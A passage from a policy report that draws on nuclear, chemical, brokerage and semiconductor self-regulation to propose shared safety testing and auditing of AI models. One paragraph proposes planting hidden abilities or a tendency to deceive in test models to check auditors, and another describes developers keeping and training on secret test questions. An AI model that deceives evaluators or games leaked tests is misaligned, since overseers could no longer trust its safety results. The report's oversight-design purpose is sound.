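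The quality of the data has been a bigger problem in Europe. ECHA checks that a registration is complete before accepting it, but examines the science later and only for some files. By the end of 2025 it had checked 16,100 files, or 23.5% of all those submitted, covering 2,380 substances, according to CIRS Group's *ECHA Releases 2025 Annual Statistics on Chemical Evaluations* (2026). ECHA reported that about three-quarters of the files it checked in 2018 lacked important safety information. The share among all files is probably lower, because ECHA concentrates on files that look doubtful. Even so, a company can get a chemical onto the market with poor data.

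Joint registration makes ECHA's checks more efficient, since each substance it examined had almost seven files on average. But it also lets one bad study support several companies' registrations. Members who bought a letter of access have little reason to look for faults in the data, because finding one could mean paying for another test.

### The same substance and a lasting result

Compulsory sharing works for chemicals because two companies can sell the same chemical. Pure benzene harms a rat in the same way whichever factory made it, so a second test would add little. A sound study from 2010 also still applies to the chemical in 2026, which is why it makes sense to argue about who should pay for it over 12 or 15 years.

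Even among chemicals, it can be hard to tell whether two products are the same substance. Products from two factories may contain different impurities, and very small particles, called nanoforms, can behave differently from larger ones with the same composition. ECHA's list of disputes from 2019 to 2022 includes several over whether companies' substances were the same, one of which concerned nanoforms. Companies that group substances too broadly could rely on a safe version's test results for a dangerous one, while those that group them too narrowly repeat animal tests unnecessarily.

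AI models differ from one developer to another and change every few months, so it is much less certain that one model's result could stand for another's. Ten years of exclusive use would also outlast any current model. The Active Site trial was already dated after six months. A FIFRA-style law would make more sense for the tests themselves than for their results. The law could require a developer that had spent $2 million designing a trial to license the design to competitors, with an arbitrator setting the price if they couldn't agree. This would suit tests with harmless contents, but not tests with secret questions, since developers could train their models on the questions.

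Such a law would also need a way to enforce compliance if a developer refused to share or pay. EPA can cancel a pesticide's registration, and ECHA's decisions matter because a company can't sell an unregistered chemical. American AI developers don't need a licence to release a model, so a regulator would have to rely on fines or court orders.

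## Industry bodies that inspect their members: nuclear power and stockbroking

An industry can sometimes discipline its own members instead of relying entirely on a regulator's fines and court orders. Nuclear plant operators in the United States fund the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects and grades their plants. Stockbrokers answer to FINRA, on which Demis Hassabis modelled his proposed testing body for AI. Chemical companies adopted a code of conduct called Responsible Care, which at first had no inspectors and hardly any penalties. Researchers have compared the companies that signed it with those that didn't.

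### How nuclear operators inspect each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident wanted the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", according to *NRC’s Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, and every company that operates a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to it since.

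INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes inspections by teams of 15 to 20 people, who visit each plant about every two years. The teams include reactor operators and other specialists from other utilities. They watch the plant's own operators in a simulator, examine maintenance, training and radiation protection, and judge whether managers put safety first. The company has to answer each criticism with a specific plan, and later teams check whether the plan worked.

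Utilities also lend staff to INPO for longer periods, typically 18 to 24 months. In January 2026 INPO had 300 employees of its own and about 60 on loan (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*). The borrowed staff know how plants currently work, and they take home ideas from the plants they have visited. AI developers could lend each other evaluators in the same way, but they would risk revealing more commercial secrets than utilities do, because an engineer who inspects another company's reactor learns little that would help take its customers.

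INPO grades each plant overall from 1 (excellent) to 5 (substantially reduced safety margin) and gives the grade privately to the company's chief executive. The number of plants in the top two grades stayed fairly constant up to 2007 even though plants were improving, because INPO kept raising its standards.

### Pressure from other chief executives

INPO has no legal authority over the utilities, so it relies heavily on embarrassment. Chief executives meet several times a year and must attend the meeting about plant evaluations, where those with poorly performing plants have to answer for them (Claims Journal, 2010). Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at his company's two Cook reactors but was less sure about two of its coal-fired units.

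If a company ignores INPO's advice, INPO's chief executive can take the matter to the company's chief executive and then to its board of directors. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership, which would make it harder for the company to get insurance. INPO had never done this as of 2007. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer sponsored by the utilities, covers damage to plants and part of the cost of replacing lost electricity, and INPO lets it read the evaluation reports. INPO can't fine a company, but slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, indicate that a plant's grade affects the cost of its insurance.

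Peer pressure has sometimes failed. INPO spent years criticising the management of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, without much effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators slept on duty in the control room. INPO's president sent the plant's owner a scathing letter the following January, and the owner's chairman and president soon left. By then the owner had lost most of a year's output to the shutdown, so it is hard to tell how much the letter alone would have achieved.

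### What the regulator sees

The NRC has its own inspectors at each plant, who must read INPO's reports on that plant. But GAO found that the inspectors could not take copies or use the reports as a basis for regulatory action. These limits protect the frankness of the reports without keeping the most serious problems from the NRC, because if INPO learns of a defect that a company is legally required to report, INPO must make sure that someone reports it.

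INPO told GAO that publishing its evaluations would make utilities less candid, and that companies might become defensive and aim only to meet the legal minimum. The argument is plausible, and NASA's confidential reporting system for pilots rests on a similar one, but confidentiality denies the public some information. Over about two years, the NRC decided against issuing around 12 public warnings because INPO had already alerted the industry privately. The NRC issued about 90 a year in that period. GAO wanted the NRC to publish its warnings regardless of what INPO had sent out.

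The NRC also cut its special inspections of plant management from ten in 1981 to between three and six a year from 1982, because INPO was making similar but more thorough evaluations. In 1991, GAO found no evidence that the NRC was still using INPO's evaluations as a substitute for its own inspections.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) relies on the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) for the training of plant staff. An accrediting board reviews each plant's courses and can put them on probation or withdraw their accreditation. INPO supports the board but doesn't make its decisions. At least three of the five members who hear each case come from outside the utilities, and the NRC nominates some of the eligible members.

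### Whether INPO made reactors safer

Nuclear plants improved greatly after 1979. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have generated by running at full power all the time, and its safety systems shut the reactor down automatically six times a year. By 2007 the median output had passed 91%, and most plants went a year without an automatic shutdown. INPO also reports that workers' total radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents both fell by a factor of seven.

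In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the fullest study of INPO's early years, Rees gives INPO much of the credit. The title refers to the operators' belief that a serious accident at any plant could ruin them all. This gave each operator a reason to care how the others ran their reactors, and INPO turned that concern into common standards and regular criticism. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) summarises other conditions that Rees thought helped: there were few companies, government regulation limited competition between them, and the NRC stood behind INPO as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

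INPO's effect is hard to separate from other changes in the industry. Every operator joined, so researchers have no non-members to compare with members. The NRC was reforming its own rules at the same time, and The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces the industry's safety culture to protesters who learned enough engineering to find faults in individual plants. Later, many states opened their electricity markets to competition and a few large companies bought up reactors. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram estimated in 2012 that these two changes raised the reactors' operating performance by about 10%.

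The absence of another accident like Three Mile Island is also weak evidence, because such accidents are rare. Suppose that, without INPO, each reactor had a one in 5,000 chance of a serious accident every year. A hundred reactors would still have a 41% chance of going 45 years without one.

INPO has missed serious problems too. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a deep hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. The corrosion had gone on for years, and neither INPO's inspectors nor the NRC's caught it when they visited the plant. INPO afterwards had every American plant discuss the case with its managers, which is a good use of an industry body.

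INPO's 40 years of expert visits probably achieved something, and its advice was probably easier to accept because it often saved money. INPO executive Jeff Place told Camacho (*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, 2026) that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. INPO's 2007 budget was less than $800,000 for each of the country's 104 reactors. Allowing for inflation, INPO would pay for itself if it prevented one shutdown per reactor about every eight years. AI developers may get less in return, since a test for biological weapons knowledge doesn't make a model run more reliably.

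### Reactor start-ups that may not join

INPO is now trying to recruit companies developing new kinds of reactor. Nine companies were in a federal pilot programme for such reactors in April 2026, and Camacho found only one of them in INPO's programme for suppliers. Another, Oklo, hoped to join that year. An adviser to a third, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit to INPO's framework because the company did not yet know how the NRC would oversee very small reactors.

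The start-ups have designs to protect, so INPO has been offering them confidentiality agreements. The start-ups also haven't yet experienced the savings that older operators attribute to INPO, and may see it as more bureaucracy. But an accident at a start-up could turn the public against every reactor in the country, harming existing operators who had no chance to inspect the plant.

The NRC plans to reduce its own inspections. Its chair, Ho Nieh, justifies this partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture, and describes INPO's process as "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". But if Rees is right that INPO is effective partly because utilities fear the NRC, reducing NRC inspections could make INPO less effective.

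### Stockbrokers and compulsory membership

Nearly every US firm that trades securities with the public must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). A 1938 law allowed stockbrokers to form associations that regulate their members under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets. Congress made membership compulsory in 1983. In 2007 the brokers' association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA, which oversees about 3,200 firms and more than 600,000 people who work for them.

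FINRA writes detailed rules on matters such as advertising, supervising staff and recommending investments. The SEC publishes proposed rules for comment and can reject them. FINRA's staff examine each firm at least once every four years, and the riskiest firms every year. If they find a serious violation, FINRA can bring a case before a panel, usually made up of one of its own hearing officers and two people from the industry. The accused can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

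The penalties range from small fines to expulsion, which puts a firm out of most of its business. In June 2021 FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million, partly for misleading them and for failures that left them unable to trade. This was the largest penalty FINRA had ever imposed, but the fine was only about 3% of Robinhood's revenue that year. The threat of expulsion matters much more to a prosperous company than a fine of that size.

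Members fund FINRA through fees based largely on their revenue, staff and trading. FINRA also keeps the fines it collects, which could tempt it to impose more of them. It says it doesn't set fines to raise revenue and restricts how it spends the money. Its bylaws give more board seats to people from outside the industry than to people from inside it. FINRA also publishes its disciplinary decisions and lets anyone look up a broker's record, so customers can learn much more about a dishonest broker than the public can about a badly run reactor.

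Lawyers call this arrangement supervised self-regulation, and Mark, in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, wants to adapt it for AI developers.

### FINRA's critics

Critics accuse FINRA both of being too soft and of having too much power. Those who call it too soft point to two huge frauds, run by Bernard Madoff and Allen Stanford, that came to light in 2008 and 2009. Each man controlled a brokerage that FINRA or its predecessor had examined repeatedly. A review that FINRA commissioned found that its examiners had missed several warnings about Stanford. FINRA replied that Madoff ran his fraud through an investment advice business, which the law did not let it regulate. It also set up a new office to detect fraud. The SEC had also received warnings about both men and failed to stop them, so a government regulator would not necessarily have done better.

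*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, 2019) uses FINRA's public records to follow American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and those advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Roughly half lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year. FINRA has since introduced a rule that can require firms with many past violations to set money aside for future claims.

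The opposite complaint is that a private organisation shouldn't be able to close a company. When FINRA tried to use a fast-track procedure to expel the brokerage Alpine Securities, the most severe penalty it can impose, Alpine argued that this was unconstitutional. FINRA argued that the SEC already supervised it closely enough. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that Alpine was likely to win on one point, and barred FINRA from expelling it before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court let the rest of the case continue. An AI body with the legal power to stop a company from releasing models would probably face the same challenge.

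### Responsible Care, a code without inspectors

Chemical companies had a strong reason to improve their reputation. In 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most of the public didn't distinguish between companies, so careful firms suffered along with careless ones. So the industry's main American trade association launched Responsible Care at the end of the 1980s and required all its members to adopt it.

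The programme covered pollution, accidents, transport and relations with neighbours, and listed more than 100 management practices, but it didn't set targets for results. A company had to keep reducing its waste but could decide by how much, and King and Lenox point out that it could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress and sent the results to the association. One of the association's board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by 2000 the association had never expelled a member for breaking the code.

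King and Lenox compared members with non-members, using the emissions that American factories must report to the government. Their data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of those companies, 130 were in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

Emissions of different chemicals are hard to compare by weight, so King and Lenox divided the amount of each by the size of spill that would require an emergency report. For a very toxic chemical, that size is one pound, so releasing ten pounds adds 10 to a plant's score. For rubbing alcohol, it is 5,000 pounds, so releasing 5,000 pounds adds 1. They then predicted each plant's score from its size and its branch of the industry. A plant that scored higher than predicted was dirty for its type, even if it belonged to a fairly clean branch.

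Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to be members, as were large companies and those with well-known names. The dirtier companies joined through adverse selection, the same problem that spoils the market for used cars, because membership was most useful to companies that had something to hide. It was also useful to well-known companies, which would suffer most if the industry's reputation got worse.

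The members then improved more slowly than the non-members, by about 0.045 standard deviations a year, a small difference but unlikely to be due to chance. After 1990, non-members' yearly cuts in emissions grew by about 11 percentage points compared with the three years before, while members' cuts grew by only about two. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have shielded its members by directing public pressure at non-members.

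Their evidence that membership did harm is weaker than their evidence that it didn't help. When they adjusted for permanent differences between companies, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That test relied on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would make them look dirtier. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so members were making progress too.

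In a later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) better accounted for the fact that companies chose whether to join. They examined 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and predicted membership partly from whether a company had belonged to the trade association before the programme existed. They estimated that membership raised a plant's pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants. This supports the harsher reading of King and Lenox's results, though it depends on the assumption that early membership of the association had no other connection with later pollution.

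*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), by the same researchers, found that the programme reduced accidents. Its main estimate is a drop of 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, or 69.3%. A simpler comparison of matched plants gives a drop of 0.66, which would be about 15% from the same starting point. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, whereas most pollution harms somebody else. A code without penalties may be enough to spread advice that companies would want to follow anyway.

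### Outside certification

The trade association tried a milder form of checking before it turned to outsiders. From 1996, people from other chemical companies visited members to review how they were applying the code, but didn't look for broken regulations. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) describes a campaign group's surveys from before and after these visits began. In 1992, the group asked 192 member plants nine questions about policies they were supposed to make public. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question. When the group tried again in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to provide the information.

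In 2002 the association approved compulsory certification by independent auditors. The requirement took effect in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to obtain their first certificate, which they must renew every three years. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King claims that a federal report credited his and Lenox's study with a direct role in improving the programme.

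Li and colleagues compared accidents at 1,460 plants between 1995 and 2010 and found no significant effect of certification. They also report that Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) found larger cuts in pollution among members once certification began. Li and colleagues explain the difference by saying that companies already had reasons to prevent accidents, so an auditor added little. Members had been falling behind on pollution, so an outside check could change what they did. Inspection is therefore most valuable for work that a company would otherwise neglect.

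### What gives an industry body power over its members

A company is more likely to neglect safety when its competitors would bear much of the cost of an accident. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, gives this as the reason self-regulation suffers from free riding. Suppose a precaution costs c and lowers the chance of an accident by p. An accident would cost the company L and the rest of the industry M. The company will take the precaution voluntarily if pL is at least c, but the industry as a whole gains whenever p(L + M) is more than c.

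If an industry body has a chance d of catching a company that skips the precaution, and can impose a penalty S, the company will take it when

pL + dS ≥ c.

In an invented example, a precaution costs $10 million and lowers the chance of an accident by one in 1,000. An accident would cost the company $5 billion and its competitors $20 billion. The precaution is therefore worth only $5 million to the company but $25 million to the industry. If inspectors would catch half of the companies that skipped it, the penalty would have to be at least $10 million to offset the $5 million a company would gain on average by skipping it.

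Nuclear operators believe that an accident at one company would do great harm to the others, which is why they lend staff to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and let it criticise them. INPO's inspectors have a good chance of finding problems, and a company that lost its membership could lose its insurance. Chemical companies also shared the damage to their reputation from Bhopal, and this led them to sign the Responsible Care code. It didn't make them follow the code, because before 2005 members who broke it faced almost no chance of detection and almost no penalty.

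Stockbrokers have less reason than nuclear operators to worry about each other, because a scandal at one firm may send its customers to another. The law requires them to belong to FINRA, and they obey it because expulsion would ruin them. FINRA therefore doesn't need the solidarity that holds INPO together, but it does need a government willing to enforce membership.

INPO also needs the government. King and Lenox report that INPO twice showed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered the plant to shut down. They conclude that penalties probably have to come from "informed outsiders", because a trade association is reluctant to punish the firms that fund it, and competition law limits the penalties it can impose. The outsiders also need data. King and Lenox could show that Responsible Care wasn't working only because the law required both members and non-members to report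 their emissions.

AI developers have some reason to fear each other's accidents, since a disaster caused by one developer's model could lead to strict rules for all of them. But a smaller failure could benefit competitors, because the embarrassed developer's customers might switch to them. As currently planned, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI would have less power over its members than either INPO in nuclear power or FINRA in stockbroking.

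## Jointly funded test facilities: semiconductors and power plants

Competitors can also fund and share a test facility. In 1987, 14 American chipmakers founded SEMATECH, a research centre in Austin, Texas, which came to focus on testing and improving the machines they all bought. American nuclear operators share a stock of metal samples with hidden cracks, which they use to test whether the technicians who inspect their pipes and reactor vessels can find cracks they haven't been told about.

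### Who paid for SEMATECH

In the early 1980s, Japanese chipmakers were taking market share from American ones. According to the National Academies, Intel co-founder Gordon Moore later said that American companies were excellent at developing new chips but not good enough at manufacturing them. A 1984 law that loosened antitrust limits on joint research let the companies work on the problem together.

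The founding members were AMD, AT&T, Digital Equipment, Harris, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel, LSI Logic, Micron, Motorola, National Semiconductor, NCR, Rockwell and Texas Instruments. The budget was about $200 million a year. GAO reported that Congress provided $100 million in each of the first two years and that the members had to contribute at least half the money.

To cover their half, members each paid 1% of their semiconductor sales, but never less than $1 million or more than $15 million (Irwin and Klenow, 1996, *High-tech R&D subsidies*). A company that sold $20 million of chips a year would have paid 5% of its sales, and one that sold $3 billion would have paid 0.5%. Smaller chipmakers such as Cypress Semiconductor said they could not afford the dues, or spare their best engineers for a year.

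Members lent SEMATECH about 220 of its 400 technical staff, for between 6 and 30 months each. SEMATECH could not sell chips, so it never competed with its members. They remained free to do their own research. Only American-owned companies could join. Hitachi's US subsidiary applied in 1988, and SEMATECH turned it down.

### From manufacturing methods to suppliers' machines

At first, SEMATECH planned to develop advanced manufacturing methods and pass them on to its members (Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH, 1989). One early goal was to narrow the circuit lines on a chip from 0.80 to 0.25 microns (thousandths of a millimetre), so that more circuits would fit.

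But a chipmaker's methods can be one of its main advantages. If one company gets 80 working chips from each silicon wafer and its rival gets 60, the first has a third more chips to sell for the same materials. It would lose that advantage by teaching the rival its methods. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that members would not commit their best engineers to the joint effort.

Meanwhile, the American companies that made chip-making machines were losing ground to Japanese competitors. The nine largest equipment makers in 1980 were all American, but by 1990 four of the top five were Japanese. SEMATECH had debated from the start whether to work on chip-making methods or machines, and it chose machines in 1989, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan. SEMATECH's spending on projects with equipment makers rose from under $30 million that year to about $130 million in 1991,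 more than half of its budget.

Machine testing was easier to share because all the members bought the machines. Each chipmaker would otherwise have had to test a new machine for itself before trusting it on a production line. If SEMATECH found that the machine broke down too often, the supplier could fix it for everyone, and no member had to reveal how it made its chips. Irwin and Klenow cite a 1991 survey by Congress's auditors in which executives listed methods of evaluating and improving equipment among SEMATECH's most useful work.

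LSI Logic and Micron left in 1992 and Harris in 1993, complaining that SEMATECH had turned from its original plan of developing better processes to giving cash to equipment companies. They had a point, because a supplier could sell its improved machines to companies that had paid SEMATECH nothing.

### The effect on members' research spending

SEMATECH could have raised or lowered its members' research spending. It might have raised spending by committing members to research that each would otherwise have left to the others, or lowered it by letting them share work that each had been doing separately. Irwin and Klenow call these the commitment and sharing hypotheses.

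The study used the accounts of 71 American chipmakers between 1970 and 1993, including six SEMATECH members, and measured research spending as a percentage of sales. Members' SEMATECH dues counted as research spending. Before 1988, members spent an average of 10.5% of their sales on research and non-members spent 7.4%. From 1988 onwards, the averages were almost equal, at 11.4% for members and 11.3% for non-members.

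Part of that change could have come from new companies, which often spend heavily on research before they have much to sell. Irwin and Klenow therefore adjusted for each company's usual level of spending, its spending the year before, its age, and changes that affected the whole industry in a given year. After these adjustments, membership lowered research spending by between 1.0 and 1.8 percentage points of sales. The six members had sales of $20.7 billion in 1991, so a mid-range estimate of 1.4 points means they spent about $300 million a year less on research.

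Irwin and Klenow take this as support for the sharing hypothesis. Sharing can save money even if joint research is a poor substitute for a company's own. In a hypothetical example, 14 members together pay half of a $200 million joint research budget, and the government pays the other half. If the joint research is as useful to each member as $20 million of its own, the members can drop $280 million of separate research in total. After paying $100 million in dues, they save $180 million. Taxpayers pay the other $100 million, so the country as a whole saves $80 million.

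Without a subsidy, sharing saves money if a dollar of joint work replaces more than 1/N dollars of each member's own work, where N is the number of members. For 14 chipmakers, that threshold is about 7 cents. For five AI developers it is 20 cents, so they would have to choose work that was useful to all of them.

The National Academies' *SEMATECH Revisited* calls the estimated effect small and only marginally statistically significant. The criticism about significance seems too harsh, because seven of the eight main estimates are more than twice their standard errors, the usual threshold. A more serious weakness is that all the evidence on members comes from six companies. The comparison would also give the same result if SEMATECH had not changed its members' spending but had led their rivals to spend more.

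Lower spending is a saving only if the members learned as much as before, and Irwin and Klenow's productivity estimates were too imprecise to show whether they did. Only five of the 14 members replied to the two economists' poll. Two said membership had let them spend less, and three said it had made no difference. By its own estimate, Intel saved $200 million to $300 million through better production, in return for about $17 million a year.

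Sharing is still the more plausible explanation, since there is no sign in the figures that members spent more. That explanation also weakens the case for the subsidy, because companies that save money by sharing have a reason to pay for it themselves. In 1994 SEMATECH announced that it would stop relying on Defense Department money by 1997.

### Pipes with hidden cracks

Technicians inspect welds in nuclear plants by moving a probe along the pipe and sending pulses of sound into the metal. A crack reflects some of the sound, but harmless features such as the edges of the weld do too, so two technicians can interpret the same echoes differently.

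The American engineering code for reactors once relied on rules for how to carry out these inspections. In 1989 the engineers who write it added Appendix VIII, which requires inspectors, their equipment and their written procedures to pass tests on samples. The NRC describes this as a "revolutionary change" and made the appendix compulsory in stages from May 2000.

The utilities formed the Performance Demonstration Initiative in 1991 to run these tests jointly (Inspectioneering Journal, 2012). They chose the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which utilities fund, to administer it. According to EPRI's *Guideline for the Implementation of Appendix VIII and 10CFR 50.55a* (2000), every American nuclear utility and three foreign ones belonged. The utilities pay for the samples and oversee the programme. EPRI designs the samples, arranges their manufacture, runs the tests and keeps the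 register of who has passed. A contractor's inspector can take the test once and show the certificate to many utilities.

The Performance Demonstration Initiative (1996) set out its rules in a programme description. It had surveyed the utilities about the pipe sizes and weld shapes in their plants so that the samples would cover them. All the flaws in the pipe samples are real cracks. Manufacturers made some by repeatedly stressing or heating the metal, and others came from pipes that cracked in working reactors.

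### How an inspector takes the test

A test on pipe welds has four main steps:

1. The inspector submits a written procedure, which fixes the equipment, the range of pipes it covers and the method for telling a crack from a harmless echo.
2. EPRI uses special software to choose samples that fit the procedure.
3. The inspector scans the samples without seeing their inner surfaces and reports any cracks, while an observer checks that they follow the procedure.
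4. EPRI grades the answers once the inspector has finished.

EPRI divides the welds into lengths of at least three inches and mixes cracked and sound lengths at random. At least two-thirds of the lengths are sound, so an inspector can't pass by reporting cracks everywhere. The pass mark depends on the size of the test.

| Cracked lengths | Cracks the inspector must find | Sound lengths | False alarms allowed |
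|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 8 | 20 | 3 |
| 15 | 11 | 30 | 5 |
| 19 | 13 | 38 | 7 |

The shortest test is for approving a new procedure, while individual inspectors are tested on at least ten cracked and 20 sound lengths. Someone guessing would pass the inspectors' test at most about once in 4,600 attempts. But an inspector who finds only 60% of cracks and wrongly reports cracks in 10% of sound lengths has about a 15% chance of passing. Over three attempts, the chance of passing at least once rises to about 38%.

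Inspectors also have to measure the cracks. If an inspector measures n cracks as m₁ to mₙ inches long and the true lengths are t₁ to tₙ, the average error is

√[((m₁ − t₁)² + … + (mₙ − tₙ)²) / n],

which must not exceed 0.75 inches. For depth, the limit is 0.125 inches. The code had originally required every length to be within one inch of the truth. The initiative objected that a single mistake could fail a good inspector, and that nervous candidates would deliberately overestimate to be safe. Under the new rule, an inspector who measures nine cracks perfectly and gets the tenth wrong by 1.5 inches passes, with an average error of 0.47 inches. One who gets every crack wrong by 0.9 inches fails, but would have passed under the old rule.

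EPRI reports that the first-attempt pass rate on these tests is rarely above 50% for experienced, certified inspectors. Their certificates evidently did not guarantee that they could find cracks reliably. The utilities might never have discovered this from routine inspections, where nobody knows which cracks are actually present.

After studying exam results from 1999 to 2006, EPRI developed a training session for inspectors to take just before the exam. It hoped better results would persuade the NRC not to demand more frequent or stricter tests. The session might raise scores without making inspectors better at finding cracks a year later, so a higher pass rate would be weak evidence of safer plants.

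The utilities have an interest in shorter tests too. The initiative reduced the number of flaws in the specimens it used to test inspectors of reactor vessels, arguing that the old tests could take four weeks including a retest and added little confidence. The change may well have been sensible, but the initiative was also paying for the tests. The NRC provided an outside check by assessing the programme in 1995 and listing 13 issues, which the initiative then resolved to the NRC's satisfaction.

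### Preventing leaks

EPRI caps or mounts the pipe samples to hide their inner surfaces. It keeps them in locked storage, or under direct or video surveillance, and protects their manufacturing records just as carefully. Inspectors are never allowed to see an uncovered sample, even after the test. After a vessel test, EPRI tells inspectors what kinds of mistakes they made, such as missing cracks or raising false alarms, but not which flaws they missed.

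The rules are stricter where samples are scarce. When EPRI retests only an inspector's length measurements, it normally shows the inspector where the cracks are, but it does not do this for certain corroded pipes from real reactors. There were also few samples of the nozzles that connect pipes to a reactor vessel. Inspectors tested on those had to show that each decision followed from the procedure, which makes it harder to use a tip from a colleague. Where possible, EPRI also gave different inspectors different areas or samples.

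A shared set of secret questions for AI models needs much the same protection, because it is also expensive to make and one leak can spoil it for everyone. Questions are harder to protect than pipes, though, because a developer that receives them on its own servers can keep an exact copy, while an inspector leaves EPRI with an imperfect memory of some echoes.

Drawing each test at random from a larger stock helps only for a while. If a facility had 1,000 questions and used 100 at a time, a developer that kept every question it was given would have about 41% of the stock after five tests. The facility would have to keep writing new questions or test models on computers that the developer did not control.

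EPRI's test also suggests a way to check AI evaluators. A joint facility could train some models to have a hidden ability or a hidden tendency to deceive, mix them with ordinary models, and see which evaluators could tell them apart. The planned Standards Authority would need something like this for its certificates to show that an auditor can find problems. The ordinary models would be as important as the flawed ones, because without them an auditor who flagged every model would appear to do very well.

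### Rules for a joint facility

A joint facility should work on something that all its members need and that gives none of them an advantage over the others. SEMATECH struggled to work on manufacturing methods because each member kept its own secret, and did better with machines that anyone could buy. Nuclear utilities gain no advantage from a rival's pipe inspector being incompetent. For AI developers, isolated test environments and tests for dangerous abilities would suit a joint facility better than methods of training a more capable model.

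The members also have to agree on who owns the results. SEMATECH at first gave members exclusive licences to its knowledge for two years, after which other American companies could use it for a small royalty. Suppliers that developed a machine with SEMATECH's help could not sell it to non-members for a year. These rules discouraged free riding, but suppliers lost sales and non-members complained bitterly. SEMATECH suspended the restriction on sales in late 1991 and also dropped the exclusive licences. Members kept the right to buy new equipment six to nine months before anyone else.

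A head start like that would be harder to defend in AI safety, where a delay could leave a competitor's model untested. AI developers could jointly own the facility's tests and let outsiders use them for a fee. The results for an unreleased model would stay with its developer and whoever had to judge its safety.

When a member leaves, it can be expensive for those who remain. If five companies split a $10 million annual budget equally and one leaves, each of the other four has to pay $2.5 million instead of $2 million. SEMATECH required two years' notice, which gave the others time to cut costs or find a new member.

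A joint facility also needs a rule on what late joiners pay, which raises the same difficulty as data compensation for chemicals. Suppose five developers spend $10 million on a facility that will last ten years, and a sixth developer joins after five years. Half the facility's life remains, so the newcomer could pay one-sixth of $5 million, or about $833,000, and each founder would get back about $167,000. The founders might fairly ask for more, since they took the risk that the facility would fail.

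## Competition law and shared safety testing

If AI developers build a test facility together or agree on how to test, they are making an agreement between competitors, which is suspect under competition law (called antitrust law in the United States). The main American rule, section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, bans agreements "in restraint of trade".

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds of agreement, including those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, as illegal per se, so the companies can't defend them by pointing to benefits.

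The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce antitrust law, but state attorneys general and customers can sue too. Customers who win can recover three times their losses. If ten million subscribers each lost $20 because of an illegal agreement, the companies would owe $600 million for $200 million of harm, and any one of them might have to pay it all. A developer's lawyers may therefore advise against a useful project even if they expect to win any lawsuit over it.

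### What makes sharing risky

Agreeing on a test method carries little legal risk by itself. Developers that use the same hacking test still compete to build the better model, and customers can compare their models more easily. The legal risk rises if the developers also agree not to go beyond the test, because then none of them can win customers by being safer.

Exchanging results is riskier because results can reveal commercial plans. If OpenAI sent Anthropic an unreleased model to test in March, Anthropic could guess that a launch was coming in April and change its own prices or release date. Felstead warns that details like these can help competitors coordinate without a formal agreement. An outside evaluator that passes on only the safety findings would reduce this risk.

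Companies can also break competition law by using a standard to shut out a competitor. In 1980, American makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, packed the annual meeting of the association that wrote a widely used electrical code with 230 recruits to keep plastic conduit out of the code. The plastic version lost by 394 votes to 390. A maker of plastic conduit sued, and a jury put its losses at $3.8 million, before the damages were tripled. The steel companies had technically followed the association's rules, but the Supreme Court held in 1988 that they were still liable. The planned Standards Authority could face a similar claim if its founders used it to deny a rival certification without a good technical reason.

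### The carmakers' case

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association over their joint work on pollution controls. The companies had been cooperating since 1953. In 1955 they agreed to share patents on pollution devices royalty-free, which looked like a good way to get cleaner cars onto the road quickly.

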